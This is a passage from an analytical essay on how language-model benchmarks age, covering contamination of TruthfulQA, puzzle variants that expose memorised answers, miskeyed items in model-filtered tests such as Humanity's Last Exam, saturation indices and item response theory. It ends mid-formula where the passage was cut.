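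Models may have learned to doubt popular claims, which would be an easy form of truthfulness training. Or they may have learned to recognize correct answers by their wording, since TruthfulQA's true answers contain more denials than its false ones. MMLU's questions come from many unrelated subjects and give models less opportunity to learn either habit.

Namjoo and colleagues provide evidence that the style of the answers matters. They trained simple classifiers on the internal representations of nine language models to separate TruthfulQA's true answers from its false ones. They then tested the classifiers on 131 new pairs about the same misconceptions, with the usual style reversed. The true answer was a plain positive statement, while the false one was longer and contained denials and hedges. Five of the nine classifiers scored below the 50% expected from guessing. The one built on Llama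 3.2 3B scored 26.7%, and retraining it on the 476 pairs that remained after the stylistic clean-up raised this to 45.0%.

On another 131 pairs of ordinary facts written in a natural style, the same classifier scored about 63% before the clean-up and 61% after it. Style had therefore caused errors mainly where it conflicted with the truth. These were small classifiers attached to fixed models, so the result doesn't prove that a fully trained chat model relies on style in the same way. But it does show that a new set of myths written in TruthfulQA's usual style would be a poor check for contamination, because a model could apply what it had learned about that style to the new items and appear to have become more truthful.

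Attempts to undo the leak after training had limited success. Chai and colleagues tested a method in which another model rewrites each question before the contaminated model sees it, but Mistral still scored 97.6% on the leaked items. Their own method slightly alters the numbers that represent the question inside the model, using a less contaminated model as a guide. This lowered the score to 53.3%, still far above the clean copy's 28.7%.

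Training on TruthfulQA does not always have such a strong effect. In *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, the models wrote free answers, and the methods tested adjusted their output as they wrote. Training on TruthfulQA data that overlapped with 27% of the benchmark raised the score by 7.5 points, compared with 1.0 point for training on outside data. But in a separate experiment that varied the overlap, 5% made no difference and 27% lowered the score by 1.5 points. Differences of this size are close to the smallest the study could detect even with all 817 questions, so the two results may differ by chance. Free answers may also give a model less opportunity to exploit the style of the printed options.

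### Leaks in released models

A simulated leak shows how contamination would affect scores, but not whether it has happened. Bang and colleagues state that TruthfulQA is saturated because training data now includes it. They do not test this in their experiments, relying instead on an earlier study that found contamination likely. The claim is plausible, since the questions and answer keys have been public for five years, but high scores are weak evidence for it because post-training and better knowledge would also raise them.

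A stronger method is to check whether a model recites test items that are not in its prompt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) did this with four public base models and 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and one new question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question, the options and the correct answer.

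Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 85.4% of the items in OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test of elementary science, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced none. The items appeared nowhere in the prompt, so better knowledge of science can't explain the match. Counting every reproduced item as wrong reduced ERNIE's score from 98.6% to 14.2%. The model might have solved many of those items without having seen them, so 14.2% is a lower bound.

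TruthfulQA was not among the 20 benchmarks, so the study is evidence that public multiple-choice tests leak, but not that TruthfulQA has leaked. The same test would be easy to run on TruthfulQA. If a model recited its items, that would be close to conclusive evidence of a leak. A failure to recite them would be weaker evidence against one, because a model can benefit from an item without reciting it word for word. A recitation test could not detect Mistral's gain on items it had never seen.

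### Corrections that no longer apply

A model can also apply a correction too broadly. Many people believe that fortune cookies come from China, and TruthfulQA rewards a model for rejecting that belief. A model that has learned to deny Chinese origins for any such food would wrongly deny that mooncakes come from China. Altered questions like the matched controls that Lin and colleagues gave GPT-3 can therefore also show whether a later model's right answers come from a memorised correction.

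The most direct experiments use puzzles. For *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 well-known puzzles by hand. Each variant kept most of the story but changed a detail so that the usual answer no longer fitted. In one of the original riddles, a dog crosses a river without a bridge and without getting wet, because the river is frozen. In the variant, it is a hot day with heavy rain, and not a single hair of the dog's fur gets wet. The river can't be frozen, and the intended answer seems to be that the dog has no fur.

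In the study, eleven models scored almost perfectly on the original puzzles. On altered versions, the six commercial models scored between 29.5% (GPT-4o) and 59.7% (o3), and the five open models between 22.1% and 49.7%. Many of the errors were what the researchers call phantom recall, in which a model confidently gives the stock solution to a puzzle that has changed. Prompts that forbade outside knowledge and unstated assumptions raised the open models' scores by 5 to 10 points.

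The variants themselves may cause some of the remaining errors. The dog riddle is a trick question, and a careful reader could object to its answer. The researchers revised wording that allowed more than one valid answer. They also rewrote 43 open-ended variants to narrow the possible answers, for instance by asking whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald.

That rewritten item also shows how a formerly correct answer can become a distractor. "The river is frozen" was the right answer to the original riddle, and it is the most tempting wrong answer to the variant because so many texts connect it with the story. A benchmark builder can find this distractor without a survey. The error is also fairly easy to interpret, since a model that solves the original but gives the old answer to the variant has probably missed the change.

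*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of Chinese problems, 158 in text and 57 with images. Seventeen people collected simple problems, mostly brain-teasers and children's puzzles, and changed each just enough that the old method of solution no longer worked. In one pair, two cars start 300 km apart, drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, and meet after 300/130 hours, or about 2.3. In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet.

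Scores on the text problems fell by an average of 52 points. DeepSeek-R1 dropped from 86.5% to 22.7% and OpenAI's o1 from 86.1% to 29.9%. The originals were chosen partly because leading models could solve them, which widens the gap somewhat. Even so, the scores on the altered problems are very low for material at this level.

A model might reasonably treat a small change as a typing error and answer the question the user seems to have meant. To test this, Yan and colleagues added a notice that the problem was correct and that the model should follow its literal wording. Scores on the altered problems were still 47 points lower than on the originals. The notice also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the unaltered problems from 81.9% to 44.4%. The researchers found that models given the notice often became too strict, for example by disputing what "fair" means when asked whether a game is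 fair.

The two studies have conflicting results on whether longer reasoning helps. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, o3, which reasons before answering, solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed and missed only 3 that GPT-4o solved, but these are different models of different ages. Yan and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with itself, and it scored 25.1% on the altered problems with extended reasoning and 26.8% without it. Using the same model makes this a better test of reasoning, and the result suggests that more reasoning time alone did not correct that model's errors.

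All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may solve most of the published variants. Some may do so because the variants have entered training data too. But the tendency had not disappeared by 2026. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports on 89 familiar programming tasks whose requirements or starting code had been slightly changed. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a recent Chinese model, fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the changed ones. Some of that drop could be because the changed tasks are harder. A second, more specific finding comes from an audit of another set of programming tasks. Kimi K3.1's output included rules that appeared only in the hidden tests, and the model kept applying a remembered rule after the auditors had edited the task to contradict it.

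The closest recent evidence on misconceptions comes from questions with a false premise, such as a question about cancer treatment that assumes a myth is true. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) tested methods that make models look for such premises. Methods that caught more false premises generally also rejected more true ones. When asked to check single premises about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 93% of the false ones but accepted only 33% of the true ones, and web search did not help it accept more true ones. On premises built from a general database of facts, it rejected 92% of the false ones and accepted 74% of the true ones.

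A benchmark made up only of myths would hide this problem. In a sample of 100 questions that people had really put to chatbots, Wang and colleagues found that about 13 had a false premise. If premises about cancer were false at the same rate, Gemini's overall accuracy would be

0.13 × 93% + 0.87 × 33% ≈ 41%.

A checker that accepted every claim would be right 87% of the time, but would score zero on a test made up only of myths. False claims may be more common in medicine than in general conversation, but they would have to make up about 42% of all claims before Gemini's tendency to doubt was more accurate than accepting everything. This is another reason for a benchmark builder to include many questions in which the familiar claim is correct.

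### Whether a fresh myth can replace an old one

The obvious remedy for an aged item is to write a new one, which is easier for some kinds of misconception than others. When the misconception is a faulty procedure, a builder can keep writing new items indefinitely. Once 1/2 + 1/3 has leaked, for example, the builder can ask for 3/4 + 1/5, where the key is 19/20 and a pupil who adds the numerators and adds the denominators answers 4/9. Having memorised 5/6 as the answer to the first item doesn't help a model with the second. Such items still age if models stop making the error, but leaked ones are easy to replace.

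Changing the names in a myth usually produces a claim that people don't believe. For example, there is a myth that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, but nobody believes this about a window. A replacement has to be another false claim that many people believe, which is harder to produce on demand. The 131 reversed-style pairs from Namjoo and colleagues are new items that reuse TruthfulQA's misconceptions. They can show whether a model depends on style, but not how it handles a misconception it hasn't seen before.

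The builder also needs a reliable source for the answer key. For a popular myth, the best source is often an article that debunks it, and a model may have trained on the same article. The better documented a misconception is, the more likely its correction is already in circulation. Keeping the new items private prevents leaks, but the items can still become easier for models through debunkings, post-training or better knowledge.

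Rumours that began after a model's training cutoff avoid most of these difficulties, but only until newer models are trained on data that includes them. They also change what the item measures, because a model trained on neither the rumour nor the facts has no basis for an answer, and the honest response is "I don't know". TruthfulQA's free-answer task gave credit for that response, but a multiple-choice item would have to include it as an option. A model with web search could also look up the answer.

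Bang and colleagues generate new questions for each evaluation instead of using a fixed list. One of their tests asks about things that do not exist, such as a bookshop with an invented name in Hong Kong, and counts how often a model describes them as real. GPT-4o did so in 42% of cases and Llama 3.1 405B in 7%. The supply of such questions is unlimited, so a leaked one is easy to replace. But they can't replace questions about human error, because they test whether a model invents things, and nobody holds false beliefs about an imaginary bookshop.

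### Keys that go out of date

A misconception item depends on a judgement about what is true, which can become outdated. One TruthfulQA question is about which Asian countries have legal cannabis, and according to its answer key, recreational use is illegal in all of them. Bang and colleagues point out that Thailand decriminalised cannabis after the benchmark appeared and later reversed course. The key was therefore right in 2021 but wrong for a time afterwards. The question also doesn't specify recreational use, so an answer about medical use could be correct.

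Evidence can change, as laws can. According to another answer key, there is no strong scientific evidence that kindergarten is crucial for children's development, but Bang and colleagues cite research that disputes this. Other keys were oversimplified from the start. According to one, nobody knows who said "sometimes a cigar is just a cigar". Llama 3.1's answer, that people often attribute the line to Freud without solid evidence, was more informative but was marked wrong.

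Bang and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 405B's multiple-choice results with the full answers it wrote to the same questions. In more than 200 cases, about a quarter of the benchmark, the model failed the multiple-choice item even though its position could have been factually correct. Outdated keys explain only some of these failures. The scoring used the probability of each option's text, and the researchers suggest that a false option could score higher because its tone was closer to the model's own.

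Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose the key is wrong on 4 of 100 questions. A model that answers 30 questions correctly loses at most 4 marks to the faulty key, and the 70 it gets wrong are real errors. If a model answers every question correctly, the key causes all 4 of its lost marks. A more accurate model can then score below one that has memorised the test, because the memorised answers match the outdated key.

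The figure of 4 in 100 is plausible. Namjoo and colleagues checked a published selection of 100 TruthfulQA questions, meant to represent the whole benchmark, and set aside 4 as time-sensitive. The benchmark's creators have also revised it. *DISCO* (2025), which uses the revised version, notes that the revision corrects typing errors and drops outdated questions. Each revision makes the test more accurate but its scores harder to compare with earlier ones, so published scores should include the benchmark version.

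Retired answer keys can still help detect contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that when ERNIE recited a programming problem, it reproduced the original's misspelling "examble", which it could hardly have arrived at by solving the problem. Similarly, if a model gives TruthfulQA's answer to a question on which the evidence has clearly changed, it may have learned that answer from the test or from other text of the same age. Asking about related facts that changed at the same time can help distinguish the two. A model that is up to date on those facts but repeats the old key has probably seen the item.

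## How items filtered against models age

People still hold a misconception after the models that reproduce it have been replaced, but an item that survived filtering shows only what one generation of models got wrong. A later model with different weaknesses can solve many such items at once, even before any of them leak into training data.

In the earlier example, models A and B did equally well on 1,000 items, but B scored 40% on the items that A had failed. If B came out a year after A, the published scores on those items would rise from 0% to 40% in that year. This would look like rapid progress, although B is no better than A on the full set.

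Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, offer a simple model of how benchmarks lose their value. An item's power to tell models apart is

φ(difficulty of the item − capability of the leading models) × (1 − exposure).

The function φ is largest when difficulty and capability are equal, and it falls as the gap between them grows. Exposure runs from 0 to 1 and covers leaks and training aimed at the test. An exposure of 0.5 halves an item's power. An item can also lose nearly all its power without any exposure if it becomes too easy.

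This formula is an assumption about how items behave, and Esposito and Zhang did not fit it to benchmark results. It also gives each item a single difficulty, although a filtered item can be hard for the model it was filtered against and easy for an equally capable one. The formula therefore leaves out the gain that B made over A.

### HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam

BERT-Large, the model HellaSwag was filtered against, scored 47.3% in May 2019. Zellers and colleagues' leaderboard shows RoBERTa at 85.2% on 25 July, 67 days later. The top score had risen only to 85.6% by March 2020, and GPT-4 scored 95.3% in March 2023.

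The leaderboard also gives separate scores for the two kinds of question.

| Test-taker | Date | Video captions | WikiHow | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large (the target) | May 2019 | 51.7% | 45.0% | 47.3% |
| RoBERTa | July 2019 | 74.6% | 90.9% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 90.1% | 98.0% | 95.3% |
| People | 2019 | 94.0% | 96.5% | 95.6% |

BERT-Large scored lower on the WikiHow questions than on the captions. RoBERTa scored higher on the WikiHow questions, having improved on BERT-Large by 46 points there and by 23 on the captions. People also found the WikiHow questions slightly easier. Much of the difficulty of these questions in 2019 therefore seems to have come from BERT's particular weaknesses, and it disappeared with RoBERTa.

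Differences in the models' weaknesses can't explain the whole rise in scores. The items weren't filtered against GPT either, yet it scored only 41.7% in May 2019, less than BERT-Large. GPT may have done worse because it had written the wrong endings. Two versions of Grover, a model from the University of Washington, scored 57.2% and 75.4% in July 2019. The items weren't filtered against either version, so the gap between them must have another cause, most likely that one was more capable.

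Humanity's Last Exam stayed difficult for longer. When the test launched in January 2025, Scale AI, which built it with the Center for AI Safety, announced that models could answer fewer than 10% of the questions. Of the models tested on the full set, which includes questions with images, o1 scored highest at 8%. By February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had reached 40.4% on the text-only questions, according to *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

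These three scores aren't directly comparable. Tools can help a model look up facts or do calculations, so the last score may overstate the improvement in the model itself. The test has also changed, from 3,000 questions when Phan and colleagues released it in January 2025 to 2,500 now. Scale AI reports that its team removed questions that were easy to answer by web search and replaced some of them from a reserve. That change should have made the test harder for models with search, so it is unlikely to explain the rise in scores.

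Both benchmarks used leading models as filters, but HellaSwag's best score rose by 38 points in about two months, while the best score on Humanity's Last Exam took 13 months to rise by 32. One likely reason is that most people find HellaSwag's questions easy, so a model without BERT's weaknesses needed only ordinary competence to solve them. Humanity's Last Exam requires specialist knowledge, which a new model doesn't gain just by having different weaknesses. Its filter also used several models, which left fewer questions that were hard for only one of them.

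### The score band that lasted six weeks

Huang and colleagues tie their claim about difficulty to 24 August 2026, the date they froze the seven-model pool for TW-Formosa-Bench, the everyday-life half of OpenTWBench. The seven models scored from 46.9% to 74.6% on the finished test.

By 14 October the public leaderboard had 108 models, with 29 inside that band, 22 above it and 57 below. Eight scored over 85%, and the best, a Gemini model, scored 91.6%. Huang and colleagues conclude that the band described the leading models for about six weeks.

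Even six weeks may be an overestimate. The pool contained only open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Some stronger commercial models may already have existed in August. If so, the band never described the best models available, and the six weeks partly measure how long it took to test them.

A test can still rank models well after its stated range of scores is outdated. Huang and colleagues call the period when the range is accurate the calibration lifetime, and the period when the test ranks models well the discriminative lifetime. In October, scores on their test still spanned 91 points. Some of that spread came from models that ignored the required answer format, but scores for the models that followed it spanned 66 points.

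Scores vary widely across the 108 models, but the test can't put the eight models above 85% in a reliable order. It can only tell the strongest of them from the weakest. At a score of 90% on 1,696 questions, the random error is about 1.4 points either way, so two models need to differ by about 2 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The eight models' scores span less than 7 points, with an average gap of under 1 point between neighbours.

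### How filtering collects miskeyed items

As with Humanity's Last Exam, a filter usually lets miskeyed items through, because it counts the true answer as a failure.

Suppose a builder has 10,000 candidate items, of which 3% are miskeyed, and the target model solves 90% of the sound ones. Of the 9,700 sound items, the filter removes 8,730 and keeps 970. It also keeps nearly all of the 300 miskeyed items, because the target passes one only if it chooses the wrong option that the key marks as correct. If it keeps all 300, the finished test has 1,270 items, 24% of them miskeyed. A model that gives the true answer to every question scores 970 ÷ 1,270, or 76%.

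In general, the miskeyed share of the filtered test is

*m* ÷ [*m* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *a*)],

where *m* is the miskeyed share of the candidates and *a* is the target's accuracy on the sound ones. The table keeps *m* at 3% and varies the target.

| Sound candidates the target solves | Sound items left | Miskeyed share of the test | Score of a perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,850 | 6% | 94% |
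| 90% | 970 | 24% | 76% |
| 98% | 194 | 61% | 39% |

Filtering against a stronger model leaves fewer sound items but about as many miskeyed ones. A 3% error rate before filtering may therefore do little harm when the model is weak but can ruin the test when it is strong.

As with TruthfulQA's outdated keys, a weaker model can outscore a stronger one if it has memorised errors in the answer key. On the test of 1,270 items, a model that solves 85% of the sound items scores about 65%, and one that solves 80% scores about 61%. If the weaker model has memorised the wrong answers keyed to 100 items, it gains about 8 points and overtakes the stronger one.

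Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave questions from fifteen well-known older benchmarks to several leading models and read every question that at least one model failed. In most of the benchmarks, over half of the models' failures were due to a wrong answer key or a badly written question. For example, one arithmetic problem says that you had 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags you had, but the answer key gives 2.

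The check by Vendrow and colleagues works because questions that strong models fail are a good place to look for faults, and a builder who filters against strong models fills a test with the same kind of question. Discarding all of these questions would also remove valid ones that the models really do get wrong. On most of the fifteen benchmarks, no model answered everything correctly even after the corrections. In one question, someone stirs coffee with a pen and "it" gets full of ink, and most of the models didn't recognize that "it" was the coffee.

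Human review before publication removes some miskeyed items, but it has to be thorough to offset the filter. In the 90% example, reviewers who caught two-thirds of the miskeyed items and rejected no sound ones would still leave 100 miskeyed items in a test of 1,070. That is 9%, three times the rate among the original candidates.

### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, audited the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, people and AI tools checked the answers against published research and found about 29% (±3.7 points) incorrect or misleading. FutureHouse suspected that the incentives used to build the benchmark had caused the problem, and it released a smaller set of vetted questions.

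The benchmark's makers responded by checking biology, chemistry and health questions themselves and revising their paper. Experts disagreed with 18% of the answers in that check, or 25% under conditions close to those of the FutureHouse audit. Most of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29% may therefore come from how each team used experts' opinions to judge an answer. The makers' estimate for all the public questions was 15.4%.

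Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation, and several models attempted each question eight times. Internal reviewers then decided which questions were sound. Two independent teams of experts proposed corrections to questions that seemed repairable, and the reviewers chose between the corrections or combined them.

The reviewers passed 668 questions as released, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The 73% that did not pass were not all shown to be wrong. Some revisions changed only the explanation, which does not affect scoring. Many uncertain questions were in subjects such as engineering and the humanities, where the reviewers often couldn't settle the answer with the expertise they had.

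One of the corrected answers concerns speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. The question was what share of the draft a model accepts when it does both jobs. The original answer was slightly less than 1, because computer chips round numbers differently in the two steps. The revised answer is exactly 1, which follows from the definition of the method. A model that reasoned correctly from the theory would have failed the original question, although the question's writer had a real effect in mind.

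The table shows how the revisions changed scores on the text-only questions. The last two columns cover only the items where Zhai and colleagues changed the question or the key.

| Model | All items, original | All items, revised | Changed items, original | Changed items, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
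| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The scores can be used to estimate how many items had faults that affected the marking. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the changed items and 10 points overall, so the changed items must be about 26% of the text-only test. Most other models' scores give the same figure. Some changes only tidied the notation, so part of that 26% was usable from the start. If models are equally good at the usable and unusable items, the usable share is the original score on the changed items divided by the revised score. This share ranges from 17% for DeepSeek to 40% for Claude Opus 4.6. The unusable items would then be 16% to 22% of the text-only test, close to the makers' own figures.

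These results are somewhat circular because the reviewers used models' answers as evidence to find faults and consider corrections, so the revised keys may match models' answers too often. Experts made the final decisions, which limits this problem. Alibaba also makes one of the tested models, Qwen3-Max, whose gain of 8.2 points was no larger than those of most competitors.

The revisions raised all seven models' scores and kept their order the same, except for separating two that had been tied. But on the changed items, Claude Opus 4.6's lead over DeepSeek shrank from 12 points to 3. Claude may have been better at guessing what a badly written question meant, or it may have been trained on the published answer keys. Zhai and colleagues did not test either explanation.

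If between 16% and 22% of the original items are unusable, a perfect model would score about 78% to 84% on the original test. Claude Fable 5.2's 74.2% would then be close to the maximum, although that score may come from a later version of the test with some of the faults corrected. The makers have also released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in October 2026, in tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

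### Which benchmarks saturate

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when it no longer separates the best models. A simple way to count saturated benchmarks is to set a threshold score. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) examined 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used, and found that models had reached 80% on 27 of them. Of the other 25, 15 dated from 2025 and eight from 2024. But a fixed threshold works badly for filtered tests. A model that answered truthfully could not reach 80% on a test with 24% of its items miskeyed, so the test would never count as saturated.

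Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, avoid this problem by comparing the top models with one another. For 60 text-based benchmarks, they took the gap between the best score *s*₁ and the fifth-best *s*₅ and divided it by the random error to expect in that gap:

error = √{[*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)] ÷ √*n*},

where *n* is the number of test items. The saturation index is

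exp[−(gap ÷ error)²].

The saturation index is close to 1 when the top five models' scores are too close to tell apart, and close to 0 when they are far apart. In the study, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had an index of at least 0.7, which the study classes as high or very high saturation.

That count depends heavily on the formula. Using √*n* keeps very large tests from dominating, but it is a choice made for convenience. When Akhtar and colleagues used *n* instead, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order, but only 18% remained in the same saturation category.

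The index also measures only how close the top scores are, so it can be high when every model does badly. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and concede that it is often hard to distinguish from saturation. A newly filtered test could show stagnation, because filtering pushes the leading models' scores towards zero.

A benchmark's age and the size of its test set were the most consistent predictors of saturation when all the factors were analyzed together. In the simpler comparison by age, 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, a small trend that was not statistically significant.

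The effect of test size on saturation follows partly from the index's formula. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 85%, the index is 0.89 (high saturation) with 100 items but 0.32 (moderate) with 10,000. Larger tests do separate models more reliably, so the advice to build them is sound, but the finding is not independent evidence for it.

Private test sets saturated about as much as public ones, but only four of the benchmarks were private, too few to show that secrecy makes no difference. Multiple-choice and other closed-format benchmarks saturated no more than open-ended ones. That comparison is stronger because each group has about 30 benchmarks and the two groups are similar in age.

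Akhtar and colleagues report that benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones, but the crowdsourced ones were also older. The expert-written benchmarks were still less saturated at comparable ages, and they suggest that expert writing and adversarial design may help. With 60 benchmarks that differ in many ways, they can't confidently separate the effect of curation from that of age. Benchmarks written entirely by models had low saturation, but they were too new for this to mean much.

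None of the study's six hypotheses concerns where distractors come from or whether items were filtered against a model, so the study can't show whether filtered items age faster than items based on human misconceptions. Answering that would require comparing benchmarks of the same age, size and subject that differ only in how their builders chose the items.

### Filtering again with newer models

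When a filtered test becomes too easy, its builder can filter again with newer models. Huang and colleagues published the difficulty of every item so that others could do this with TW-Formosa-Bench without writing new questions.

Filtering an existing set again makes it smaller. The best model on the leaderboard fails 8.4% of the 1,696 items, or about 142. If a builder kept only those, a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about 8 points either way, which is too large to separate similar models. Dropping only the items that every model in a new pool solves would keep more of the test but lower the best model's score less.

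Filtering a second time also raises the miskeyed share further. In the example with 1,270 items, a newer model that solves 80% of the 970 sound items would leave 194 of them, along with nearly all of the 300 miskeyed ones. The miskeyed share would rise from 24% to 61%. Adding new questions keeps the set from shrinking, but the filter will collect miskeyed items from them in the same way. A builder therefore needs to check the keys again after every round, and the remaining items are the ones whose keys take the most expertise to check. Esposito and Zhang expect the cost of replacing hard items to rise ever more steeply as models improve. They assume this in their model, and their supporting data come from micro1, a platform for expert labour, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

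Even if every answer key is correct, scores on a version built with a new filter can't be compared with earlier scores. Suppose a model scores 90% on the first version and its successor scores 30% on the second. The successor may be much better, but a reader couldn't tell from those two scores. Running both models on both versions would help, if the older model is still available. The comparison would still favour whichever model wasn't used as a filter. If the second version was filtered against the older model, the successor would have the same kind of advantage on it that B had over A.

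A builder can track progress by setting aside a random sample of the candidates before filtering and testing every new model on it. The sample will become easy in time, but its scores will be comparable from year to year, and the filtered part can change as often as necessary. In the example of 10,000 candidates, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 30 miskeyed items, so a perfect model would score about 97% on it.

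## Explaining a failure or ranking the models

A company choosing between two language models wants test items with discrimination, meaning that they separate stronger test-takers from weaker ones. A developer whose model has failed the test wants items with diagnostic value, meaning that the wrong option a test-taker picks helps to explain the error. These two properties can conflict, because some misconceptions mainly attract people who have already learned part of the subject.

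### Two items and three groups

Suppose 300 people take a test that includes a misconception item and a plain item. An examiner sorts them into 100 weak, 100 middling and 100 strong test-takers by their scores on the other questions. The misconception item asks for 1/2 + 1/3 and offers 2/5 as a distractor. No mistake is especially common on the plain item, so errors spread evenly over its distractors.

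| Number choosing | Weak | Middling | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconception item: key | 30 | 20 | 80 |
| Misconception item: 2/5 | 20 | 65 | 15 |
| Misconception item: the other two distractors together | 50 | 15 | 5 |
| Plain item: key | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| Plain item: each of three distractors, roughly | 27 | 17 | 7 |

The simplest measure of discrimination is the high-minus-low index that Lee and colleagues used. It is the number of correct answers in the strong group minus the number in the weak group, divided by the size of one group. The index is (80 − 30) ÷ 100 = 0.50 for the misconception item and 0.60 for the plain item.

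The point-biserial correlation uses everyone's results:

[(*M*₁ − *M*₀) ÷ *s*] × √[*p*(1 − *p*)].

*M*₁ is the average score on the rest of the test among test-takers who got the item right, *M*₀ is the average among those who got it wrong, *s* is the standard deviation of all those scores, and *p* is the share who got the item right. If every weak test-taker scored 30 on the rest of the test, every middling one 50 and every strong one 70, the correlation is 0.41 for the misconception item and 0.49 for the plain item.

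The plain item scores higher on both measures, and the middle group's answers barely affect either. If 50 test-takers in the middle group, instead of 20, had chosen the key on the misconception item, the index would still be 0.50 and the correlation would still round to 0.41.

Item response theory, the standard mathematics of modern testing, describes how the chance of a right answer changes with ability. Its two-parameter logistic model is

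probability of a right answer = 1 ÷ {1 + exp[−*a*(*θ* − *b*)]}.

Here *θ* (theta) is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, meaning the ability at which the chance of success is 50%, and *a* is its discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. If the three groups have abilities of −1, 0 and 1, the formula with *a* = 1.39 and *b* = 0 gives 20%, 50% and 80%, exactly the results on the plain item. For the misconception item, the best fit has an *a* of about 1.1 and predicts 19%, 42% and 69%. The 42% is twice the middle group's actual success rate. The formula can't fit the results better because, when *a* is positive, the predicted chance of success always rises with ability.

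The plain item ranks models better over the whole range of ability, but a benchmark may not need to cover the whole range. The misconception item puts the weak and middling groups in the wrong order, but it separates the middling and strong groups by 60 points, compared with 30 for the plain item. It is therefore the better choice, even for ranking, when all the models being compared are middling or better.

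Most of the middle group chose 2/5 on the misconception item, which suggests what they may believe, while the plain item shows only that half of them failed.

### Success that dips before it rises

Real pupils produce this pattern too. Sadler (1998), in *Psychometric Models of Student Conceptions in Science*, analysed a 47-item astronomy test that 1,250 American pupils in grades 8 to 12 took before and after a course. Each item had one correct answer and four distractors based on ideas that pupils had expressed in interviews, open-ended tests or earlier research. Sadler added 62 Harvard students and professors to set the top of the ability scale.

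On 45 of the 47 items, the fitted chance of a correct answer fell and then rose as ability increased. On all 47, at least one distractor became more popular and then less popular.

One item asks what causes day and night, and the correct answer is that the earth spins on its axis. Pupils with an ability of −2 (two standard deviations below average) had a 63% chance of choosing it. The chance fell to 46% among pupils of moderate ability and then rose to 100% as ability increased further. The distractor that the earth moves around the sun was most popular at an ability of −0.4. These pupils had learned that the earth orbits the sun but wrongly used this to explain day and night.

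Another item is about why summer is hotter than winter. The correct answer, that the sun is higher in the sky, was chosen by 12% of pupils. The belief that the earth's distance from the sun changes peaked at −0.1. A more refined mistake, that the northern hemisphere's distance from the sun changes, peaked at 1.2, and the correct answer reached 50% only at 1.7. A pupil who moves from the first wrong answer to the second gains no marks, though Sadler counts the move as progress.

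The dips call for some caution. Sadler estimated that the test measured ability precisely only above about −0.9, so the left-hand end of each curve, which covers the weakest pupils, is the least certain. The 63% starting figure for day and night falls in that region. As Sadler acknowledges, the study also compares pupils of different ability at one time rather than following individuals for years. It is good evidence that moderately able pupils prefer certain wrong answers, but weaker evidence that each pupil passes through those answers in order.

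Conventional test makers tend to remove such items. Sadler cites a 1987 study by Narode, who found that mathematics items with the most common wrong answers as distractors were harder and discriminated less than items without them. Narode suspected that standardised tests leave out these items because they lower a test's reliability. Yet the dips largely averaged out over Sadler's 47 items, and the expected total score rose smoothly with ability over the range that the test measured well. A test can therefore contain many items with such dips and still rank people sensibly.

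### Scoring the option chosen

The conflict arises partly from marking every wrong answer as zero. Suppose an examiner has to guess from one answer whether a person is weak or middling, with both equally likely. If the examiner knows only whether the answer was right, the best strategy succeeds 55% of the time on the misconception item and 65% on the plain item. If the examiner also knows which option the person chose on the misconception item, guessing "middling" for 2/5 and "weak" for any other answer succeeds 72.5% of the time. Knowing the option doesn't help on the plain item, because every distractor there is equally strong evidence that the person is weak.

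Bock (1972), in *Estimating item parameters and latent ability*, gave a formula that uses this information. In the nominal response model, the chance that a person of ability *θ* picks option *k* is

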